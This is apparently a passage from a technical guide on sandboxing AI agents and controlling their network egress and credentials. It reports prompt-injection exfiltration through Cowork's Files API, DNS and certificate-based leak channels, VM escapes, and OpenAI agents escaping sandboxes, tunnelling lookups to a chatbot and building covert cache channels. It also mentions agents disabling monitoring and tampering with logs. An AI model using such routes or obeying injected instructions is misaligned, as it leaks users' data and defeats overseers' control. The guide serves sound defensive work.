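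### Did the standard components hold?

In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor, the standard components across all three deployments, had worked as intended, but that software it had built around them had failed. Its main example was its own proxy for Cowork's network traffic, which checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it.

Three flaws in Claude Code that researchers reported between mid-2025 and January 2026 also fit this account. Claude Code was supposed to ask whether the user trusted a project folder, but it processed some of the folder's contents before asking, so a hostile project could run code before the user had accepted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by delaying that processing until after the user accepted.

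The claim has since become harder to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI showed that an agent in Cowork's local virtual machine could reach data outside the permitted folder by using a Linux kernel flaw and a writable connection to the Mac's files. The kernel, a standard component, failed to keep an ordinary user from gaining full control of the virtual machine. The agent did not need to break the hypervisor, because Cowork's configuration already gave the virtual machine's most privileged user access to the host's files.

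Anthropic had written in May that nothing on the host was visible except the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder. That was evidently true only while the guest kernel kept its users apart. The failure therefore came from both a standard component and the way Anthropic set it up.

Other evidence counts against trusting a component just because it is widely used. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier flaws in gVisor's network code and cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines. It proposes putting the component that checks an agent's requests in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine. Anthropic's advice to prefer well-tested components is still sensible, since a new design has had less scrutiny. But Anthropic's record covers only the failures that it found or that others reported to it, and a standard component can still have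 an undiscovered flaw.

### Patches and nested layers

Techzine reports that Linux developers had patched the kernel flaw in mid-June. Anthropic classified the Cowork report as "informative" and did not release a specific patch. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids this route to the user's computer. The Next Web reported in July that people who ran it locally remained exposed unless they tightened the configuration.

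Running a virtual machine means keeping at least two kernels up to date, the host's and the guest's. Updating the Mac does not by itself update the Linux system inside Cowork. Products built on open-source isolation software also need separate updates. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the software's developers typically released fixes on the day they disclosed a flaw, but the products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. In May 2026, the default self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without updating its copy of Firecracker. An outdated copy may not have a serious flaw, but its operator has to check. For hosted services, the researchers often couldn't tell which version was running.

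Agents have also become better at looking for flaws. In March, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called SandboxEscapeBench in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Models could exploit known weaknesses in containers, but none solved the test's kernel-level cases, as Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports. By July, that result was no longer a safe guide to what agents could do, because OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Prasakis writes that the agents discovered and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to reach the internet.

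Marchand and colleagues guarded against real escapes by running each test container inside a virtual machine. The benefit of such nesting depends on how separate the layers are. If A is the event that an attacker breaks the inner layer and B the event that the attacker breaks the outer one, then:

P(escape) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking the inner layer and then a 10% chance of breaking the outer one, the chance of escape is 1%. In the Cowork case, control of the guest gave access to the host's files, so P(B | A) was close to one and the outer layer added little. Two containers on the same host kernel have a similar weakness, because one kernel flaw may defeat both. A container inside a virtual machine gives better protection if an attacker who fully controls the guest still has no privileged connection to the host.

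An operator can test for this by assuming the attacker has full control of the guest and listing what the guest can still reach. For the team's assistant, that list should contain the files for the current task but not the rest of the server or the deploy key. The administrator should also know who updates each kernel and how quickly.

### Harm through permitted files and connections

Even a flawless sandbox can't stop a harmful action that its rules permit. The assistant has to write to the code repository to do its job. If the poisoned email persuades it to add a harmful change there, the kernel will allow the change as an ordinary write to a permitted folder, and a stronger hypervisor won't stop it either.

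A confined agent can still cause harm later, outside the sandbox. In eight of the attacks in *Names Are Not Objects*, the agent stayed confined throughout but left a harmful file in the project. All eight attacks succeeded when the developer later ran the files outside the sandbox.

Permitted connections create the same problem. If the assistant may post to the team's code-hosting service, it can put private customer mail in a public issue without breaking a network rule. Abdollahi and colleagues run the agent and its supervisor in separate hardware-isolated virtual machines, but their guarantees still exclude the misuse of authorised remote services. The operator can reduce this harm by giving the assistant fewer files and narrower access to each service, and by having someone review its changes before they run anywhere else.

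## How do egress controls stop data from leaving, and where do they leak?

Egress controls are rules, enforced outside the agent, on which outbound connections or requests it may make. Most network filters check which server a program contacts but not what it does there, so an assistant allowed to reach a code-hosting service can post private mail on it. The strength of egress controls depends on how much of each request the filter can read and on whether every request passes through it.

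### What a filter can see at each stage

Suppose the assistant asks the code-hosting service for the comments on a pull request. The request leaves the machine in four stages:

1. **Name lookup.** The program asks a resolver, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), for the numeric address behind the service's name. A filter can see the full name and the type of record requested.
2. **Connection.** The program connects to that address. A filter can see the address and port number, but a large hosting company may serve thousands of sites from one address.
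3. **Encryption.** The program and the server agree on encryption keys in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The program's first message normally includes the server's name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication.
4. **Application request.** The program sends a method (such as GET to read or POST to submit), a path that identifies the resource, headers that often contain a credential, and sometimes a body. Encryption hides all of this, so a filter can see only the amount and timing of the data.

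A program can send data out through a name lookup even if every attempt to connect fails. If the resolver doesn't know the answer, it passes the question to the server responsible for that domain, and the domain's owner can read the name the program asked about.

To read the application request, the operator needs a proxy that accepts the program's encrypted connection, decrypts and inspects the request, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. This works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The cloud company Vercel sells sandboxes with such a proxy. According to its *Sandbox firewall*, the proxy decrypts traffic only for domains where the operator has set rules that change, forward or answer requests. For other allowed domains, the proxy reads the domain name in the handshake and passes the encrypted traffic through.

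The filter also has to be where the agent can't avoid it. Many programs obey a setting that tells them to use a proxy, but a hostile program can ignore it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a scoring scheme that gives such settings one point out of four for strength. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), written for Vercel, describes the company's firewall, which runs on the host and redirects outgoing TCP connections and name lookups through itself, so even a program with full control of the microVM can't switch it off.

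### From no network to rules on accounts

The simplest control is to disconnect the sandbox from the network completely, blocking even name lookups. This suits jobs whose inputs are already in place, such as running tests with preinstalled libraries. Tuttle points out that it makes many other jobs impractical, because an agent may need to copy a repository, install a package or upload its result.

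An organisation with enough resources can give its models a stored copy of web pages instead of internet access. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI began restricting internet access in its research systems, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. These models browse a stored collection of web pages, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The system still has some outside connections because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments.

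The usual compromise is an allowlist, which permits the listed items and refuses everything else. A list of IP addresses works for any protocol and suits a fixed server such as an internal database. It works poorly for websites, because their addresses change and often serve unrelated sites too. It can also leave name lookups open. In Vercel's firewall, a policy that allows addresses but no domains lets the sandbox look up any name, even if all the addresses belong to the company's private network.

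A list of domains is more precise, but the filter relies on a name the program supplies. A program could name an allowed site in the handshake and a different site in the encrypted request. If one company hosts both sites and doesn't check that the names match, the request reaches a site the operator never allowed, as Vercel warns in its documentation. Many hosting companies reject mismatched names, but the firewall doesn't by default. Vercel recommends allowing domains that serve a single purpose, or setting a rule that makes the firewall replace the name in the request.

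Operators can also allow more domains than they intend. An allowlist entry that covers every subdomain of a storage service may include space that anyone can rent.

A proxy that reads requests can restrict their method and path, but its rules are easy to misunderstand. In Vercel's firewall, a request that matches no rule goes to the allowed domain unchanged, so a rule for one path does not block other paths unless the operator adds a final rule that rejects everything else. An attacker who controls the proxy can read every credential and document that passes through it.

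Rules on accounts check whose credential a request carries. They matter most at services where anyone can register.

| Control | What the filter checks | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| No network and no lookups | Nothing, because it refuses all traffic | Data in the agent's replies, in files that others open, or in covert channels |
| Address allowlist | Address and port | Data sent to any site at that address, and lookups if the resolver is open |
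| Domain allowlist | Names in lookups and handshakes | Data sent to any account at an allowed site |
| Proxy that reads requests | The real site name, headers and contents | Anything that its rules don't cover |
| Rules on method, path and account | Whether this account may perform this operation | Data sent through a permitted operation |

An agent limited to GET requests can still leak data, because the URL path or a search term can contain private text, and anyone who can read the destination's logs can read that text. A GET-only rule is most useful at sites where the attacker can't see who requested what.

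### What an allowlist entry grants

An operator usually adds a domain for the sake of one function. Let F(d) be everything that a caller can do at destination d, using any account. If the filter checks only destinations, the agent's reach is the union of all these functions:

R = F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ)

The team puts its code-hosting service on the allowlist so that the assistant can fetch and submit code. The entry also lets the assistant open public issues, create repositories, upload attachments and start automated jobs that may have their own network access. The service accepts any valid account, including one that an attacker created. If the service later adds file sharing, the assistant can use that too, without any change to the allowlist.

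Finer rules shrink each term. If A(d) is the set of operations that the operator permits at d, the reach becomes:

R = (F(d₁) ∩ A(d₁)) ∪ … ∪ (F(dₙ) ∩ A(dₙ))

An agent can reach destinations outside its allowlist through an allowed service that has its own internet access. GitLab (2026) explains this in its analysis of OpenAI's July incident, in which an agent exploited a package proxy that its sandbox was allowed to contact.

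### The Claude Cowork Files API case

Anthropic learned from Cowork how much access one entry on a list of allowed domains can grant. By default, Cowork's virtual machine could send web traffic only to listed domains. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list helps protect users against prompt injections that steal data. The list included Anthropic's own API, through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. That API also stores files in the account of whoever uploads them.

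In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which describes an attack that used this second function. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and gave Cowork a document that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and, without asking for approval, uploaded a loan estimate that included partial Social Security numbers to that account.

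PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, a user building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent customer records out the same way. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

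Cowork's proxy let the request through because Anthropic's API was on its list of allowed destinations, and the rule covered the server but not the account. Anthropic's servers couldn't catch the mistake either, because a request from Cowork looked like one from any other API customer. A log would not have helped much, since Anthropic says such a theft appears afterwards only as a successful, authorised call.

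By May 2026, Anthropic had fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for its session, so it rejects any request in which a hidden instruction has supplied the attacker's key. If Claude uploads a file with the session's token instead, the file goes to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the API fetch something on the caller's behalf.

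Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting capabilities than as filtering destinations. Anthropic's fix applies that idea to one destination, so any other service on the allowlist where an attacker can open an account needs a similar rule.

The proxy's position inside the virtual machine is a weakness. Anthropic put it there because requests from Cowork can be identified only inside the machine. An attacker who takes full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy, and the kernel flaw that researchers used against Cowork in July gave an agent that control. A proxy on the host would be safer if the host could give each virtual machine its own identity and check the session token itself.

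### Name lookups in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

In Cowork, the data went to an approved server, but in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter it left before the program had connected to any server. The service runs code for AI agents in Firecracker microVMs. Customers can give it public internet access, put it in a private network they control, or choose a sandbox mode. Amazon Web Services (AWS) originally advertised the sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026).

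BeyondTrust, a security company, found that programs in sandbox mode could still look up public domain names. Its researchers used the lookups and their answers as a two-way channel to run commands and retrieve stored files. Ordinary connections to outside servers still failed, so a test that only tried to open a web page would have missed this channel.

The harm from a leak depended on what the interpreter could read. The customer controls the interpreter's access to AWS by assigning it a role, which is a set of permissions. The default role in AWS's starter kit let it read all of the account's files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and all the secrets in the account's secrets manager, which is far more access than most data analysis requires.

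BeyondTrust reported the flaw in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, AWS replied that the service worked as expected, because programs need name lookups to reach S3. AWS advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use the private network mode.

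In mid-April, AWS closed the channel after all, and BeyondTrust says data can no longer leave this way. March coverage, such as The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, still describes the behaviour as intended. BeyondTrust's own article also still contains some older statements that AWS won't fix it.

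A program can't connect to S3 by name without looking the name up, so AWS had a point in March, but a resolver can answer lookups for S3's names and refuse all others. OpenAI adopted this kind of rule after an incident on 20 September 2026 that involved no outside attacker. According to Diario TI, a research model had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The model found that the resolver forwarded lookups to the internet and used them to send questions to a public chatbot.

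OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The company then added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

Closing the lookup channel does not restrict access to S3. Many companies store data there, so an AgentCore customer should also check whether code in the sandbox can write to someone else's storage.

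### Vercel Sandbox's domain filter

Vercel's firewall applies its domain list to both DNS lookups and connections, so it would not have the gap that AgentCore's open resolver created. According to Vercel's documentation, the firewall is a critical tool against exfiltration, and a policy that lists specific domains blocks traffic to all others.

In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a way around the list of approved servers. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that an agent could send a specially made certificate to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing data from the sandbox to a server the attacker had chosen. The firewall did not block the transfer because the sandbox itself had connected only to the approved server.

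AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time to develop a patch and did not yet know how. Vercel did not immediately respond to her request for comment. As of 13 October 2026, there was no patch; operators can check Vercel's notices for a later fix. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

The account comes from AIR, which sells security for AI agents, and Vercel had not publicly confirmed it. But the mechanism is plausible, because ordinary servers sometimes contact other machines to check a certificate. Until a fix appears, an operator can reduce the risk by allowing connections to fewer servers and disconnecting the sandbox before it handles private data. If the certificate travels in the handshake, a firewall that ends the agent's connection and opens its own may stop the certificate from reaching the approved server.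 Vercel's firewall does this only for domains with the relevant rules, and neither company has presented it as a fix.

### Tools that fetch pages from outside the sandbox

A sandbox's network rules apply only to requests that start inside it. Many agents fetch web pages with a tool that runs outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process or on the vendor's servers. The URLs this tool requests can include private text that the model has just read, so data can leak through the tool even when the sandbox has no network access.

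Anthropic moved Cowork's local connectors, which are programs that link Claude to other software, out of the virtual machine along with the agent loop. The connectors were hard to audit there, and some needed access to databases on the user's computer. The virtual machine's network rules still cover code that Claude runs inside it. Anthropic treats a local connector like any other program the user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

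It is harder to assess whether Anthropic's egress controls cover all web access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork pass through proxies that enforce network and file policy. In July, Borah (2026) wrote in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that web search and web fetch bypass Cowork's egress controls entirely, and that Anthropic documents this. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents. Both statements could be true if the search and fetch tools follow a different policy from the virtual machine's domain list.

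An operator can safely test whether the agent's fetch tool bypasses the allowlist by setting up a web server that isn't on the list, using the tool to request a page from it, and checking the server's log for the request. If it appears, the operator can route the tool through the same proxy as the sandbox or turn the tool off. Borah recommends turning off web search unless users need it.

Browser tools need a separate check. Borah notes that Cowork's browser integration uses the person's real Chrome browser, with its logged-in accounts. A rule that requires the user's own account would do little there, because the browser is already logged in to it. Some chat apps also fetch a preview of any link in a message, so an agent can send data to an outside server just by posting a link with the data in its address.

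### Covert channels

Even if an operator finds every tool and filters every connection, some ways to send information remain. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) with the example of a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else and wants to be sure it can't leak the data to the program's owner.

Lampson distinguished several routes by which a program can leak data. It can write to storage that the program's owner can read, or hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also use a covert channel, which is something nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light computation while another program on the same machine measures how much the system slows down. The signal is noisy, but a suitable encoding can make it reliable as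 long as the first program has some measurable effect on the second.

Covert channels are hard to close because any resource that two programs share can become one if the first program can affect what the second observes. Removing that effect requires giving each program its own hardware or making its resource use look the same whatever data it handles. Both waste capacity, so Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channel can carry instead.

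The value of such a limit depends on the size of the data. A channel that carries one bit per second takes a little over four minutes to leak a 256-bit key and about 25 years to leak a 100-megabyte mailbox. Narrowing a channel therefore protects large collections of data well but short secrets badly, which is a good reason to keep the deploy key out of the sandbox.

Allowed requests can form a covert channel too. If the assistant may fetch any of 16 documentation pages and an attacker can see which one it chose, each fetch can convey log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Limiting the number of requests slows the leak but doesn't stop it.

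OpenAI's tests show that current agents can use shared hardware this way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that agents in separate microVMs exchanged test secrets through timing differences in a shared processor, without a network connection or shared files. OpenAI had asked them to communicate, and in most tests it had pointed out the channel or supplied a protocol. Most channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit.

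This threat is unlikely for the team's assistant. An attacker would need to control the agent and also run a program on the same physical machine, and emailing the support mailbox gives them only a chance of controlling the agent. The team should restrict name lookups and uploads long before it pays for dedicated hardware.

### An egress policy for the team's assistant

The team can start by giving the sandbox no direct network access. The gateway, which runs outside, communicates with the model and the chat service. Programs in the sandbox can reach only a proxy on the host, which looks up names for them and applies these rules:

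| Connection | Allowed | Refused | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting service | Reading the company's repository and submitting changes for review, from the company's account | Other repositories, public issues and other accounts | The assistant can't report bugs to outside projects |
| Internal package store | Downloads of approved packages during setup | Publishing, and all access after setup | A new library has to wait for the administrator |
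| Documentation sites | Reading pages on a short list of sites | The rest of the web, including links in customers' mail | The assistant can't open a page that a customer mentions |
| Production servers | Nothing | Everything | Each release needs a separate, approved step |
| Name lookups | Names of the services above, through the proxy | All other names | A new service fails until someone lists it |

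Two of the assistant's tools run on the gateway and need their own rules. The mail tool may read the support mailbox and save drafts, but a person has to send each reply. The message tool may answer only in the conversation that started the turn. Any web fetch tool has to use the same proxy and list of sites. The team should also turn off link previews for the assistant's messages.

The package store needs internet access to fetch new packages, so it could become the kind of relay that OpenAI's agents exploited. The administrator should patch it promptly and allow it to connect only to the package sources it copies from.

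Under this policy, if the assistant follows the poisoned email's instruction to post the deploy key to an outside address, the request fails at the name lookup. If the attacker supplies an account at the code-hosting service instead, the account rule blocks the upload. If the instruction is to include the key in a reply, the reply stays in the drafts folder until someone reads it. Unlike the first two protections, this one depends on that person noticing the key.

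The policy can't stop every disclosure. The assistant is allowed to submit code changes, so it can put text from a customer's email into one, where everyone with access to the repository, perhaps including the contractor, can read it. A filter could search submissions for customers' names or addresses, but the assistant could evade it by rewording or encoding the text.

The assistant can still do most of its work, such as summarising mail, running tests and fixing bugs with the libraries it already has. The rule limits research most, because the assistant can look up why an unfamiliar library fails only on the listed sites. The team could relax the rule for tasks that involve no private data, for example by giving the assistant wider web access at the start and removing it before the assistant opens any mail.

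Tuttle recommends changing access by stage in this way, and Vercel's firewall can replace a policy while the sandbox runs. Before opening the mail, the runtime has to confirm that the stricter policy has taken effect. Otherwise, if the update failed, the assistant would read the attacker's text with the old access still in place.

Operators should also check what happens when the controls fail. GitLab's sandbox for its Duo agents, which uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime, checks requests against a list of allowed domains. If the sandbox can't start, the agent runs without it by default, and the job log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead, although GitLab can't guarantee complete isolation if a project supplies its own software image. The sandbox always allows four destinations, including the host machine, regardless of the project's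 own list.

An empty allowlist is worth testing separately. Vercel's firewall blocks all traffic when the policy is empty, but GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's runtime did not properly enforce the network limit when the operator allowed no domains. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. Before then, an operator who chose this strictest setting could have had an open connection without knowing it.

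The administrator can test the controls from inside the sandbox by trying to look up an unlisted name, connect to an unlisted address, use a test account at the code-hosting service, and send a forbidden type of request to an allowed site. All four attempts should fail, and the administrator should repeat them after every update to the sandbox or proxy. A colleague who asks to add a domain to the list should also specify the operation and account they need.

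## What should be kept outside the agent's sandbox?

The egress policy for the team's assistant works only if the assistant can't change it. Suppose the poisoned email leads the assistant to run a program that takes full control of its sandbox. The attacker can then read, change or delete anything inside. If the list of allowed sites is a file in the sandbox, the attacker can add a site to it, and if the proxy runs there, the attacker can switch it off. Credentials, logs and the agent loop are exposed in the same way if they are kept in the sandbox.

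### Policy and its enforcement

OpenShell, the NVIDIA runtime underneath NemoClaw, enforces its policy outside the agent's process, where, as NVIDIA explains, the model's output can't influence it. NVIDIA has described OpenShell as an early preview, and its layout has changed during 2026. Abdollahi and colleagues describe these parts as of November:

| Part | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Outside the sandbox | Takes policies and credentials from the user, creates agents and relays messages to them |
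| Supervisor | Outside, one for each agent | Checks outgoing connections against the policy, adds credentials and opens the real connections |
| Broker | Inside, without special privileges | Starts the agent, intercepts its network calls and limits its files with Landlock |
| Outer fence | Around the sandbox | Blocks every network path except the channel to the supervisor |

When the assistant requests the comments on a pull request, the broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination against the policy, opens the connection itself and passes data in both directions. An attacker who takes over the broker can forge requests, but the supervisor checks them like any others, and the fence blocks attempts to bypass the supervisor. The broker's file limits are weaker because they depend on the sandbox's kernel, and an attacker who controls that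 kernel can ignore them.

In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* still described the supervisor as running inside every sandbox. A July test by Red Hat, which sells a product that runs each container in a Kata virtual machine, shows why this matters. Red Hat set up the same coding agent with OpenShell alone, with Kata alone and with both. It then tried to send secrets to an outside server and, separately, ran an exploit for a known Linux kernel flaw.

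OpenShell alone blocked the transfer of secrets, but the kernel exploit compromised the host. Kata alone contained the exploit but didn't block the transfer. With both in place, neither attack succeeded. Red Hat has a commercial interest in recommending two layers and reported only one attack of each kind, but the results are to be expected because OpenShell's supervisor shared a kernel with the agent and Kata doesn't inspect what a program sends.

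Red Hat did not try the two attacks in sequence. In its combined setup, OpenShell runs inside the virtual machine, so its supervisor still shares a kernel with the agent. An attacker with a different kernel flaw might take over the guest, disable the supervisor and then send the secrets out, since the virtual machine doesn't filter traffic. Putting the supervisor in a second container doesn't solve this if both containers use the same kernel. A supervisor on the host, or in another virtual machine, would keep running after an attacker took over the guest.

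Anthropic's Cowork also enforces some of its limits inside the guest virtual machine. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic listed for this machine in May 2026, only two would still work if an agent gained full control of it.

### Configuration that the agent can edit

An agent that can edit its own limits can bypass them without attacking the program that enforces them. OpenClaw gives its agent a tool for changing the gateway's configuration, but the tool works only in turns that the owner starts. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes how the protection around this tool failed.

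OpenClaw's maintainers had protected sensitive settings with a denylist of settings the agent could not change. They updated the list by hand and did not add some new settings to it. In versions before 2026.4.23, a steered model could therefore change settings for command execution, network proxies, credential forwarding and the operator's policy controls. The changes could survive a restart, so one poisoned email could have weakened the assistant's limits for everyone who used it afterwards.

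The April fix replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent can now change only a few prompt and model settings and the rules on when a mention in a group chat starts a turn. The main difference is that the agent can no longer change a new setting that developers forgot to classify.

Only the owner's turns could reach the tool, but the maintainers still rated the flaw as high severity because OpenClaw's security model treats the language model as untrusted.

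The allowlist covers only this tool, so an unsandboxed shell could still edit the configuration file directly. The administrator also has to run the shell in a sandbox that excludes the gateway's files. Changes to the assistant's limits should come from an account the assistant can't use.

### Credentials

An attacker who finds a credential in the sandbox can copy it and use it from elsewhere, even after the operator has deleted the sandbox. A credential proxy prevents the copying because it adds the secret to approved requests outside the sandbox:

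1. The operator stores the real key outside the sandbox. In OpenShell, the gateway stores it, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Details*.
2. A program in the sandbox sends a request with a placeholder where the key belongs.
3. The proxy checks the request against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request to the real server.
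5. The proxy passes the server's response back to the program.

The last step can expose the key if the server repeats it in the response. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials that, if copied, are useless without a second, private key.

An attacker who controls the sandbox can still use the key through the proxy for as long as that control lasts. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる*, a Japanese report on an August 2026 article by Docker, describes this limit in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs. A developer's SSH key, which proves their identity to a code-hosting service, stays on the host. Docker connects the sandbox to a helper program that authenticates with the key so that the agent can submit code. Malicious code in the sandbox can't take the key, but only the network rules limit which servers it can use the key on while it runs.

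A proxy would stop the attacker from copying the team's code-hosting credential, but the attacker could still submit changes in the company's name until somebody shut the assistant down.

The operator can limit the value of any credential by replacing it with a short-lived, scoped token (one that permits fewer operations). For example, the session token that Cowork gives its virtual machine has reduced rights, and revoking it leaves the user's login intact.

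An experiment with leaked keys suggests that giving credentials a short lifetime won't stop a fast attacker. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 container images, which are packaged copies of software, on public registries. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round of 100 images, automated scanners used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute of publication, 93% within five minutes, and all of them within 15. If those keys had been tokens that lasted an hour, they would all still have been valid when a scanner first tried them.

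Giving the OpenAI keys a short lifetime would have prevented much of the loss. Scanners tested the keys soon after publication, then mostly left them unused for weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody sent 143 requests with a single key in less than a day and emptied the account. The researchers suspect the thieves had sold the keys in the meantime.

Restricting what a key could do was more effective. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had limited permissions, and nobody ran a model with any of them. These scanners search public registries, so their speed doesn't predict how quickly the sender of the poisoned email would act. But anyone who receives a key on their own server can use it as soon as it arrives.

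The team could give the assistant a one-hour token to read one repository and submit changes for review. The gateway would issue a new token when a task needs one. It should check the task before each renewal, or an attacker who still controls the sandbox will keep receiving new tokens.

### Binding a secret to its destination

A credential proxy also needs a rule about where each secret may go. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes applied that rule. Developers' keys never entered the sandbox, as Docker had promised, but the proxy on the host could still send them to a server that nobody had approved.

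The destinations come from an agent kit, a packaged configuration that developers can download from a third party. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker had recorded which service and domains a developer agreed to when approving a kit's request for a credential. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the software security company Endor Labs, found that the proxy never checked the recorded domains. Kennedy's *CVE-2026-136998*, published on the day of the fix, explains that a kit could get one approval honestly, then redirect the real key in a later update.

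Let A(k) be the domains that the developer approved for key k, and let K be the domains named in the kit's current version. The proxy should have sent the key to a domain d only under this condition:

d ∈ A(k)

It checked only that some approval for the service existed, and then sent the key to any destination in a set that the kit's author controls. The author can change that set after the approval.

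The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) describes how Kennedy obtained approval for a kit that named only Anthropic's API, then replaced it with a version that named his own test server. The proxy sent a dummy key to that server without a new prompt. The approval remained in effect even after the sandbox was deleted. A new version of a kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's network allowlist without a prompt, loosening a limit meant to confine it, much as OpenClaw's agent could.

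Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. By default, all the sandboxes on a machine use the same stored keys, so one malicious kit could expose a key that other projects depended on. As of 1 December, nobody had reported an attack, and it was unclear whether Docker's cloud sandboxes had ever had the same fault.

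On the newer version of the standard scoring system, Kennedy rates the flaw's severity 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it 5.6, both of which count as medium. Only Kennedy's score includes harm to the account that a stolen key opens. That makes it more useful to someone running an agent, because the proxy was supposed to protect that account.

Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations separately for API keys and login tokens. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that Docker now treats an old approval as missing if it lists no destination. PCQuest advises developers to review their kits' permissions, replace any keys a kit may have exposed and use narrower credentials.

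Developers can't tell from the policy log whether they need new keys, because redirected requests appeared in it as ordinary allowed connections, with no record that the proxy had added a key. Anyone who ran third-party kits on an affected version should therefore replace the keys those kits could use.

### The agent loop

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop from the virtual machine to the host for reliability. If the virtual machine fails to start, Claude can still answer the user and help diagnose the problem.

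Moving the loop outside the sandbox also improves security. If the loop runs inside, an attacker who controls the sandbox also controls the loop. They can rewrite the conversation, invent tool calls the model never proposed, and tell the user everything went well. The loop's checks, such as which tools the current sender may use, become unreliable. If the loop runs outside, a hostile program in the sandbox can only return output to it. That output can still contain injected instructions, and moving the loop does not stop them from misleading the model.

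In exchange, the user has to trust more software on the host. A loop on the host parses whatever the sandbox returns, and a flaw in that parsing could expose the user's own files.

File tools need similar care because a folder the user has shared can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic warns that software must follow such links before checking whether a path is allowed, or the link can lead out of the folder.

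Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to any code the agent runs. But the virtual machine doesn't limit the loop itself or the local connectors, which now also run on the host.

OpenShell uses the opposite arrangement. The agent, its connection to the model and its tools all run inside the sandbox, while a supervisor outside controls network access and holds the credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent loop can lie to the user but gains no new network destinations or credentials. Both designs can work if the loop has little authority. A loop that runs on the host with the user's full permissions is riskier than either, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can reach everything the user can.

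The administrator should run the team's gateway under its own account, in a separate container or virtual machine, without the deploy key. A flaw in the gateway would still expose its chat and model credentials and the conversations it stores.

### Logs and visibility

If the only log is inside the sandbox, an attacker can delete the entries that show what they did. Agents have also done this without an attacker. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, audits after recent escapes found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

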